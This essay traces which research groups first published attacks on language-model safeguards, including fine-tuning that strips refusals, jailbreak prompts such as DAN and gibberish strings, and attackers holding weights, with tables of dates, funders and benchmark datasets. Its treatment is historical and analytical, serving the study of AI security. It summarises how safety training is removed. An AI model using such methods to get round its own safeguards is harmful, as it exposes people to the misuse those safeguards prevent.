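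If that is right, a group can publish first and still make little difference. The dates of similar papers give a rough way to estimate how much. Take one group's papers out of the record and see how long everyone else would have waited:

delay = (earliest date among the remaining papers) − (earliest date among all the papers)

The estimate assumes that the remaining papers would have appeared on the same dates. If later researchers took the idea from the group, the true delay is longer. If somebody abandoned a similar project after the group published, the true delay is shorter, because that project's paper would otherwise have come out. The estimate also depends on deciding which papers describe the same threat model and which authors belong to the group. For attacks on language models, those two decisions affect the answer more than the dates do.

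### Fine-tuning attacks

In October 2023, three groups reported within eight days of each other that a little fine-tuning removes a chatbot's refusals. Two more groups followed before the end of the year. In the tables below, a dash means the funder is unknown.

| Date in 2023 | Work | Institutions | Stated aim | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October | Yang and colleagues | UC Santa Barbara, Fudan University, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Protect open models from malicious users | — |
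| 5 October | Qi and colleagues | Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM, Stanford | Make customised models safer | US National Science Foundation, US Army and Navy, Amazon, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and others |
| 12 and 31 October | Gade and colleagues; Lermen and colleagues | Summer alignment programme, Palisade Research, Conjecture | Warn developers against releasing weights | Center for AI Safety (computing) |
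| 9 November | Zhan and colleagues | University of Illinois, Stanford | Test GPT-4 for OpenAI | Open Philanthropy, in part |
| 21 December | Pelrine and colleagues | Mostly FAR.AI | Test new kinds of access to GPT-4 | — |

The group in the third row had the clearest safety motive. Its mentor, Jeffrey Ladish, had helped build Anthropic's information security team. He now directs Palisade Research, which studies the offensive abilities of AI systems in order to understand the risk of losing control of them. The group's two papers came out on 31 October and cite both earlier groups.

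The group had described its results in forum posts on 12 October, a week after the first publication. One of these posts, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training*, warned that releasing a model powerful enough to defeat humanity would "all but assure an existential catastrophe" if fine-tuning could remove its safety controls. The post mentions similar results by Yang and colleagues. It also links to the paper of 31 October, so somebody edited it after 12 October and may have added the mention of Yang and colleagues later too. Either way, the first publication would have come no later without this group.

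The previous month, at a closed US Senate forum, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology said that Llama 2 had given his engineers detailed instructions for making anthrax. This was not an earlier example, because Hays and Metzger (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg confronted about Meta's Llama 2 AI*, report that it happened "after some prompting" and do not mention fine-tuning. Harris was a campaigner making a public claim about harmful output, and one forum reader placed him with AI ethics rather than with work on existential risk.

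The answer is less clear for attackers who use a provider's fine-tuning interface. Yang and colleagues attacked only models whose weights they had downloaded, so the paper by Qi and colleagues was the first of these papers to cover closed models. Without it, the GPT-4 study by Zhan and colleagues would have been the first, 35 days later.

### Harmful outputs

Here the academic work came first by a wide margin.

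| Date | Work | Institutions | Stated aim | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | He and Glass | MIT | Find inputs that make dialogue models insult or threaten users | — |
| 2019 | Wallace and colleagues | Allen Institute for AI, two universities | Improve security and understand what models learn | US National Science Foundation, DARPA |
| 2019 and 2020 | Dinan and colleagues; Xu and colleagues | Facebook | Build chatbots that avoid offensive language | Facebook |
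| 2022 | Perez and colleagues | Mostly DeepMind | Find offensive replies before users do | DeepMind |
| 2022 | Ziegler and colleagues | Redwood Research | Practise avoiding catastrophic failures | — |
| June and July 2023 | Three jailbreak papers | Google, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Center for AI Safety and others | Test whether safety training survives a hostile user | — |

The early dates would be the same without Redwood, DeepMind and Anthropic. A paper by He and Glass had stated the attacker's goal four years before Redwood's paper, and Facebook was already paying people to attack its systems.

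Someone could object that those early models had little or no training to refuse, and that the important threat model is a user who extracts what a chatbot has learned to withhold. The relevant papers are then the three from the summer of 2023. All three have authors with some connection to safety research or to people in it, so a generous classification might attribute all three to safety research. But other people had already adopted this threat model. Qi and colleagues cite a blog post about jailbreaking ChatGPT on the day of its release, and an empirical study of ChatGPT jailbreaks by Yi Liu and co-workers from May 2023, a month before the earliest of the three. The automated attack by Andy Zou and colleagues was a new technique for this threat model, and might have taken longer to appear without them.

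### Attackers with the weights

The answer for weight access depends heavily on how narrowly one defines the threat model.

| Date | Work | Institutions | Stated aim | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adi and colleagues | Mostly Bar-Ilan University | Prove who owns a model | — |
| 2019 | Staged release of GPT-2 | OpenAI | Limit deception and abuse | OpenAI |
| November 2022 | *Self-Destructing Models* | Stanford | Make published models hard to adapt for harm | Open Philanthropy, Knight-Hennessy scholarship |
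| October 2023 | Yang and colleagues | As above | As above | — |
| 2024 | Rosati and colleagues | Mostly universities in Canada, Britain and Germany | Stop people from retraining open models for harm | — |

Watermarking researchers published first if the threat model covers any attacker who retrains a model to remove a trained behaviour. They had no interest in catastrophic risk, so the threat model would have appeared just as early without safety researchers.

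If the threat model requires an attacker who wants harmful output, OpenAI was considering such an attacker in 2019. OpenAI counts as safety-motivated by the institution test. Without OpenAI, there is a gap of at least three years between the full release of GPT-2 in November 2019 and the Stanford paper. The gap probably exaggerates OpenAI's effect, because it was deciding what to do with its own model, and any other laboratory with a similar model would have faced the same decision.

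The Stanford paper was the first of these to combine the harmful goal with a definition that other researchers could test against. The next paper about an attacker who retrains published weights to cause harm came from Yang and colleagues 10 or 11 months after it, and the next defences against that attacker came in 2024, more than a year after it. Those are the longest delays for a fully specified threat model in this history, but whether safety researchers should get the credit depends on one person's fellowship.

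### Counting Peter Henderson each way

Peter Henderson co-wrote both the 2022 Stanford paper and the October 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues. He was at Stanford when they appeared, and both papers acknowledge an Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship. They are academic papers if classified by institution, but safety-motivated if classified by funder.

The next table gives the estimate both ways. The middle column excludes only papers from organisations devoted to AI safety and from companies that count as safety-motivated. The last column also excludes papers supported by Open Philanthropy.

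| Threat model | Safety organisations removed | Open Philanthropy papers removed too |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful output | No delay | No delay |
| Fine-tuning open weights | No delay | No delay |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | No delay | No later paper left in the list |
| Retraining published weights for harm, counting from 2022 | No delay | 10 or 11 months |
| The same, counting from GPT-2 | At least 3 years | At least 3 years 10 months |

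For the fine-tuning interface, the last column excludes every group. Qi and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues both had some Open Philanthropy support, and most members of the remaining group worked at FAR.AI, a safety organisation. Someone else might still have tried the experiment, but the list of known papers doesn't show when that would have happened.

The last column probably gives the funder too much credit. Henderson was one of seven authors on the 2023 paper, and the others' support included grants from the US National Science Foundation and prizes from the US Army and Navy. The rule that credits this funder would also classify the paper as military research. In addition, a Stanford doctoral student without this fellowship might well have found another stipend and written the same paper.

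The stated-aim test gives yet another result. Yang and colleagues warned that terrorists could use altered models to build bombs or chemical weapons, which sounds like concern about severe harm. If that warning makes them safety researchers, every fine-tuning paper in the first table is arguably safety-motivated, and no academic group outside safety research is left that could have published next. Almost anyone who writes about misuse will mention a serious example, so a test this broad settles the dispute by definition.

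Merton fitted great scientists into his theory by describing them as people who make many discoveries, each of which somebody else would eventually have made, so it takes several others to replace them. Henderson fits that description on a much smaller scale. Removing Henderson's papers changes the estimates more than removing everything by the summer-programme group, which had a much more explicit safety motive.

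### Product releases as triggers

Under the rival account, two product releases are the obvious explanation for why groups with different motives ran the same experiment in the same fortnight. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, and OpenAI began offering fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo in August. Yang and colleagues published 78 days after Llama 2 came out.

Qi and colleagues begin their paper with these releases, pointing out that Meta's guide to Llama 2 recommended fine-tuning it for particular products and that OpenAI was advertising the benefits of doing the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Developers had put a lot of effort into safety training and were now inviting customers to train the models further. A researcher could wonder how this would affect the models' refusals without being worried about human extinction.

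The summer-programme group had the idea shortly before Llama 2 was released. Ladish told Filan (2024), in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, that they started with Alpaca, a Stanford model built on the first Llama that refused some harmful requests. They switched to Llama 2 when it came out a few weeks later. Meta had promised that safety would be a priority for the new model, and Ladish thought it had done a decent job, so Llama 2 was a more convincing target.

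Ladish also said that most people already expected the attack to work, though as far as he knew nobody had tested it. Pranav Gade, who built the altered 13-billion-parameter model, wrote in a forum comment that some success had seemed quite certain from the start and that the open question was what resources it would take. Gade described the main point of the work as a threat model that Meta and the wider community should consider.

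This supports the rival account more than the claim. When people widely expect an experiment to work and it costs less than $200, somebody will probably run it soon. The papers added a measurement, which matters because a developer can dismiss a suspicion more easily than a refusal rate. But several groups supplied that measurement.

Hobbyists were also close. Gade and colleagues listed versions of Vicuna, Llama 2 and Falcon that other developers had already released without safeguards. According to their forum post, most of the uncensored Llama 2 models were built from the base model, which had no safety training to remove. The hobbyists weren't doing research and stated no threat model. Still, anyone who looked at a popular model-sharing site in the autumn of 2023 could see that safety training did not control what people did with open models.

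The same explanation works well for harmful outputs, since the three jailbreak papers came within about eight months of ChatGPT's release.

It doesn't fit *Self-Destructing Models* well, because the first version came before both ChatGPT and the Llama leak. The 2023 revision cites the leak as a reason for developers to assume that attackers will eventually get the weights, but it also gives examples of misuse that didn't depend on Llama. In one, somebody fine-tuned GPT-J, an older open model, on posts from the forum 4chan and set it to post there. So this kind of misuse was already visible before ChatGPT and the Llama leak, but few researchers had acted on it.

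Some of the triggers also came partly from safety research. A fine-tuning attack removes a model's safety training, and the usual method for that training, learning from human ratings, developed from a 2017 paper by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and co-workers. If safety researchers had never existed, chatbots might have learned to refuse in some other way, since Facebook was already training its bots to avoid offensive subjects in 2020. But it is hard to say whether the same attack would then have worked, or when anyone would have tried it. The removal estimate can't account for this because it removes only a few papers, not the products they attacked.

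### Gavin Leech's estimate

The removal estimate deals with one idea at a time. Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, had tried in 2020 to estimate academia's whole contribution to AI safety. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* began with the number of academic computer scientists working on AI and multiplied it by the share of their work that might help:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

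C is the share of academic AI work that aims to make systems more capable, and S is the share devoted to short-term safety. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that also helps short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term problem of controlling very advanced AI.

Suppose, for illustration, that C is 90%, S is 5%, and both overlaps are 10%. The relevant share is then 0.9% + 0.5%, or 1.4%, which is 1,260 people out of 90,000. Leech's 80% discount for work not aimed directly at the problem leaves the equivalent of 252 people. For comparison, Leech used a review of 2019 that covered about 110 AI researchers, most of them in or near the dedicated safety community.

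SL appears in both terms, so the estimate of academia's contribution doubles if SL doubles and falls to zero if SL is zero. Nobody had measured SL. Leech acknowledged that the estimate would not hold if short-term and long-term safety were separate problems.

Leech also had to decide how to count people like Henderson. Leech guessed that perhaps a third of the dedicated safety work took place at universities, and assigned all of it to the safety community to avoid counting it twice. That was reasonable for a cautious estimate of what academia did by itself, but it means the comparison was never simply between universities and other places.

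Buck Shlegeris, who credited the dedicated groups with about 70% of the work by value, thought the 80% discount was much too small. If an 80% discount made academia's contribution equal to that of the dedicated groups, a 70–30 split would require a discount of about 91%. Another commenter thought that working on a topic for the wrong reasons might make the work only 10% less useful, but would not have been very surprised by 98%. Under the same assumption, academia's contribution would be four and a half times that of the dedicated groups with a 10% discount, and a tenth of it with a 98% discount.

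Shlegeris also pointed to a tension in Leech's post, which named nine useful academic contributions from about two decades, including adversarial training, but described two pieces of work from the safety community in 2019 as more significant. Leech replied that the nine were only the ones that had come to mind. In a later comment, Leech said that the post's numbers were wrong but its argument was sound.

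Two other replies are more relevant to threat models. One commenter suggested that a growing field makes good progress on problems near its main interests but much less on distant ones. If so, academic researchers should be slow to adopt a threat model until it concerns a product everyone is studying, and quick after that. The dates for fine-tuning attacks and for *Self-Destructing Models* fit this pattern, though a handful of papers can't establish it.

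Another commenter, who was deploying AI models in hospitals, argued that companies had strong commercial reasons to make their systems robust. The commenter expected Google and Microsoft to work hard to prevent bad behavior in language models after embarrassments such as Microsoft's Tay, and thought much of the work at Anthropic and Redwood was not very neglected. That prediction was good for harmful outputs but applies less well to open weights, because a company is less embarrassed when a stranger's altered copy of its model produces something terrible than when its own chatbot does.

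None of these estimates accounts for timing. Academia could do most of the useful work on a threat model and still start three years late, roughly the delay Jacob Steinhardt had allowed for some of Dan Hendrycks's robustness papers.

### Priority, influence and independence

Yang and colleagues gained no obvious advantage from publishing a day before Qi and colleagues. Three months later, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI published a policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024), that presented the work of Qi and colleagues, one of whom had been at Stanford. If policymakers learned about the attack from that brief, removing Yang and colleagues' paper would have changed little for them, but removing Qi and colleagues' might have changed a lot.

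Several papers may also be more persuasive than one. Interconnects' *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs*, a newsletter post, responded to a series of safety papers from the previous few weeks and still concluded that developers should release their weights. Filan remembered at least three October papers that did basically the same thing. They used different models and methods, and a result that holds up in three laboratories is harder to dismiss as a mistake. The removal estimate leaves this out and gives the second and third papers no value. Ladish wanted everyone to know that whoever has a model's weights can easily remove its safeguards, and being first was not his main aim.

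Yang and colleagues and Qi and colleagues published a day apart, so neither group is likely to have taken the experiment from the other's paper. But the groups were not fully independent, because they had read some of the same earlier work. Both cite the summer's jailbreak papers and *Self-Destructing Models*, and Qi and colleagues describe their attacker's goal as consistent with that of the jailbreak papers.

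It is therefore fairly easy to answer what would have happened without the summer-programme group alone. A fairer test of what the safety community contributed would be to remove all the earlier papers linked to safety research, including the jailbreak papers and the one on self-destructing models. The October papers might still have appeared, because Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo would have been just as easy to retrain. But they might have come months later, or treated the loss of safeguards as a product fault rather than an attack.

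Abandoned projects could shift the estimate the other way. A group halfway through the same experiment in October 2023 would have seen at least three others publish it and had little reason to finish. Its paper would have been the best evidence for the rival account, but it has no publication date because the group never wrote it.

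## What academic researchers and official bodies took up, and from whom

A group that doesn't publish first can still shape a field by supplying data and methods that later researchers use. Influence through datasets is the easiest to trace, because researchers normally name the datasets they use.

### Shared data

Qi and colleagues, a largely academic team, got both the attack data and the public test for their fine-tuning attack from people with links to safety organisations. They took the harmful examples from Anthropic's red-teaming data. They wrote their own 330 test requests but did not release them at first, partly because altered models had answered some with what might be real links to malicious websites. So that others could check the results, they repeated the tests on a public list of harmful requests that Andy Zou and colleagues had written for their 2023 work on attacks using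 gibberish strings.

That public list of 520 harmful instructions, AdvBench, became a standard test. A 2025 survey of jailbreaks, *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, describes a version with matching pictures for models that accept images. Two 2026 papers, *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* and *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, still use the original, combining it with HarmBench, a later benchmark whose developers included staff of the Center for AI Safety.

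WMDP is the usual test for knowledge of weapons. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025), a paper on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, credits the test to the data company Scale AI. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety also co-authored WMDP.

Among defences against harmful fine-tuning, by contrast, the most popular dataset came from a university. Huang and colleagues list 38 of these defences, along with the harmful data each used. Sixteen used BeaverTails, a collection of questions with safe and harmful answers from an alignment group at Peking University. Only eight used data from Anthropic, AdvBench or WMDP, even counting two that reused the examples Qi and colleagues had picked from Anthropic's data.

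Using a dataset is also weak evidence of taking up somebody's ideas. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 benchmarks for jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination. Papers cited a benchmark more often if its authors were prominent and its code ran without changes. Only 39% of the code repositories ran without changes. Code quality, by standard measures, made no detectable difference. A researcher may choose AdvBench because it is famous and easy to download, without sharing its authors' concerns.

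Some of these datasets would also have been easy to replace. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful requests, and the summer-programme group wrote 783, so if AdvBench had not existed, somebody would soon have published another list. WMDP is harder to replace because writing good questions about dangerous biology requires specialists.

Data probably spread further between safety researchers and academics than discussion did. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed research on existential risk from AI as "very fringe". Many safety researchers published on their own forums and skipped academic conferences. Funding reached academics more easily. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, including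 universities. It is also Transformer's main funder.

### Refusal training

The new attacks also depend on refusal training, which is usually done with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that came out of alignment research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* covers 80 safety papers from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. The largest topic was better use of human feedback, with 31 papers, while robustness had 10.

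If this counts, safety researchers deserve some credit for every attack on refusals, whoever published it. But companies had commercial reasons to train their chatbots this way. According to the same review, learning from human feedback makes a model more helpful to customers and less likely to insult them and embarrass its owner.

Developers could also have produced refusals with simpler methods. Qi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Federico Bianchi and co-workers fine-tuned the first Llama model, which had no safety training, on everyday instructions mixed with examples of refusing harmful requests. The model became safer.

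Qi and colleagues used the same refusals to weaken their own attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The more refusals they added to the training data, the lower the harmfulness rate:

| Refusals added to 100 harmful examples | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% |
| 10 | 72.1% |
| 50 | 26.4% |
| 100 | 23.0% |

This is weaker evidence than the Llama experiment because GPT-3.5 Turbo already had safety training, so the added examples may have preserved old refusals rather than taught new ones. Still, a company that wanted a polite chatbot in 2022 could probably have built one without the safety researchers' method.

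The argument from refusal training is also too broad. By the same reasoning, the Google researchers who invented the transformer, the network design behind these models, would deserve credit for jailbreak research. Their work made that research possible, but they did not introduce the threat model.

### How quickly the field grew

Chu and colleagues counted nearly 50,000 papers on the safety of language models in the two years after ChatGPT's release. They collected 382 other papers from well-known reading lists to compare with their benchmarks. Of these, 246 were about jailbreaks, 103 about hallucination and 33 about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The reading lists reflect their editors' interests, so these numbers don't give each topic's share of the field.

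Fine-tuning attacks are a much smaller subject, and the tables in the survey by Huang and colleagues make it possible to follow their growth. These are the dates when each listed method first became available, with one apparent misprint corrected:

| Year | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 3 |
| 2024 | 7 | 28 |
| 2025 | 11 | 6 |
| 2026 | 0 | 1 |

Six of the defences appeared in February 2024, within five months of the first attack papers. Academics had responded slowly to *Self-Destructing Models*, which came out before ChatGPT. The contrast is good evidence that they move quickly once a product makes an attack practical.

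The apparent sharp drop in defences after 2024 is probably a result of how Huang and colleagues collected papers. They completed their main search in September 2024, added later papers as they found them, and call their list of defences selective. They also found papers mostly by checking who had cited the early ones, so they could easily have missed people who worked on the same problem without citing those papers. This may make the field look more dependent on its founders than it is.

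Academic researchers published two of the three defences from 2023 before the October attack papers introduced the attacker. One was a method to stop models from forgetting earlier training, and the other was Bianchi and co-workers' mixture of instructions and refusals. Huang and colleagues later counted both as defences because they address the same loss of safeguards.

By 2026 the new attacks were an established topic in security surveys. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* covers only fine-tuning. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* is broader and puts harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks in the same class as data poisoning. It gives classical adversarial attacks little space because other surveys already cover them well. It classifies attacks by whether they start from data or from a model and by which of the two they affect. It does not list direct editing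 of a model's weights, so the threat model of an attacker who holds the weights seems to have spread less completely than the other two.

Academic incentives may explain part of this speed. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. The imbalance was larger at security conferences and journals, which had 2.1 attack papers for every defence paper. Zhang argues that attacks are easier to publish because an attack paper only has to show that a system fails under an untested threat model, while a defence has to survive everything reviewers can think of. If so, career incentives push academics towards new threat models even when they have no interest in catastrophic risk.

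### Severe misuse and ordinary toxicity

Safety researchers worried about new attackers mainly because someone might use a model to build a weapon or attack a computer network. Academics adopted the attackers' methods much more readily than they adopted this concern.

Of the 61 attacks and defences in the two tables by Huang and colleagues, only three list a dataset mainly about weapons: OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, the *Deep Ignorance* filtering experiment, and an attack that used questions about improvised explosives. This is an undercount, because the table omits WMDP from the entry for TAR, for example, and general lists such as AdvBench include some dangerous requests. But AdvBench also contains profanity, threats and misinformation, and a typical success rate counts them all equally.

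Safety benchmarks in general have the same problem. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them, using a broad definition of safety that includes bias and toxicity. They found that 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail results. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

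Yu and colleagues suggest weighting each result by how often people actually make that kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 95.1% of test requests for hateful or toxic text. Such requests made up about 0.14% of a large sample of real conversations. Multiplying that share by the 4.9% of requests the model did not refuse gives about 7 harmful answers per 100,000 requests of all kinds.

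Weighting failures by likelihood would be useful to a company that wants to know how often its chatbot offends people. It could be badly misleading for severe misuse, because hardly anyone asks for help with a biological weapon, so failures on those requests would get a weight close to zero. Yu and colleagues also recommend multiplying likelihood by severity, which would correct this. Researchers would then have to decide how many insults are as bad as one useful answer about a pathogen. Most benchmarks count each as one failure, which avoids that decision.

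Academics had tested for offensive output since 2018, so safety researchers did not introduce it as an attacker's goal. Measuring whether an attacker gains dangerous expertise looks more like their own contribution, and it is the part the rest of the field has been slowest to adopt.

### Old habits and new ones

Most academic researchers kept working on norm-bounded attacks for years after the 2018 criticism. In Zhang's sample, the gap between attack and defence papers was widest in 2021 and especially large at computer-vision conferences. Zhang thinks this probably reflects the long influence of adversarial examples. The sample also includes attacks on privacy, so it does not measure how many researchers kept working on small perturbations.

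Research on language models quickly developed similar habits. Huang and colleagues recorded which attacks were used to test 31 fine-tuning defences. Twenty-eight were tested only against the simplest attacks, in which the attacker uploads ordinary harmful or harmless examples without trying to hide or strengthen them.

Jailbreak research has a similar problem. In the benchmark review by Yu and colleagues, 170 of the 210 benchmarks tested known risks with prompts or triggers fixed in advance. The 2026 study of few-shot demonstrations used six jailbreaks, including "DAN", a role-playing prompt already well known in early 2023. A defence that stops DAN may still fail against a new prompt that someone could write in an afternoon.

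Javier Rando made the best-known complaint about this in an essay for ICLR Blogposts. Rando compared jailbreak research to ImageNet, the image-recognition contest in which teams competed for years to raise a single score. Rando noted that people testing defences still mostly use the original gibberish-string method from 2023 and ignore its many slightly better successors. If nobody uses those successors, even as tools, it is unclear what they contributed.

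Rando wanted researchers to avoid working on new jailbreaks by default, with exceptions such as those that defeat a defence people believe to be strong. Colleagues objected that small projects train newcomers and build knowledge that may later lead to something important. Rando largely agreed, but thought newcomers could learn just as well on problems where their work would matter more. Rando also accepted others' point that deployed systems were becoming more robust, but attributed most of the improvement to companies adding hidden components around their models, which protect users but from which outsiders learn little.

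The complaint that finding another jailbreak does little for safety is now well known, but the practice continues. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) cites Rando's argument to that effect, then presents an automated way to choose the best jailbreak for a request. The paper may still be useful because it examines what an unskilled attacker can do with existing methods.

Rando's argument gives only limited support to the claim about safety researchers. It shows that academics tend to keep working within a threat model once they have adopted it, but they can also adopt a new one within months, as they did in response to fine-tuning attacks. Safety researchers also have this habit to some degree, since they built several of the benchmarks on which everyone now competes.

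### Company and government documents

Several AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangers they test for and how they will respond. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In its May 2025 version, Anthropic told its testers to assume that outsiders might jailbreak a model or steal its weights, and to test versions without harmlessness training. That instruction makes sense only if refusals are easy to remove. OpenAI's staff used the "High" risk level from their company's framework when they retrained gpt-oss.

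The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to meet some of their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, companies should use safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, and protect models against unauthorised release and theft. The Code therefore covers versions of all three new threat models. Its suggested safeguards include phasing in access and, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*, fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests.

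By July 2025, when the Code came out, anyone who followed AI security knew about these attacks, so their inclusion does not show who brought them to the drafters' attention. The choice of harms is better evidence of who influenced the drafters. A talk at FAR.AI, *The EU Code of Practice*, lists four risks that every company following the chapter must manage: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control in particular concerned AI safety researchers long before most security researchers took an interest in it.

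The backgrounds of some of the people involved suggest the same. Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, led one of the working groups behind the chapter. One vice-chair was Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI. But the drafters were a mixed group. In a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking.

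Companies' existing frameworks also overlap with the Code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched companies' existing practices to its measures. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, then wrote a template framework for companies to copy, based mainly on the Code and partly on elements common to earlier company policies. Safety organisations have therefore helped turn these threat models into routine paperwork, which may affect more models than another research paper would. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter could influence expectations for advanced AI outside Europe.

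Britain's guidance on AI security came from the cybersecurity tradition. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* said that the work was mainly about cyber risks to AI systems, not wider questions of safety. The resulting voluntary code applies to all types of AI. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), the code tells organisations to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. A security researcher with no concern about catastrophic risk could have given the same advice. The UK government's *Government response on cyber security for AI* treated the most powerful models separately and promised binding rules for the few companies that develop them.

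In 2023, Qi and colleagues tried to change the threat model behind proposed US laws. They wrote that debates about regulation mostly assumed attackers could not modify the most advanced models. A bipartisan plan in Congress, for instance, emphasised licences and tests before release, but they pointed out that a customer could change the model after it had passed those tests.

Proposed laws have also affected academic threat models. In their survey, Huang and colleagues describe a customer who corrupts a model to get its provider into legal trouble. This customer has a motive only if providers are liable for what their models do. Huang and colleagues give the example of SB-1047, a California bill that the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored and the governor vetoed in 2024.
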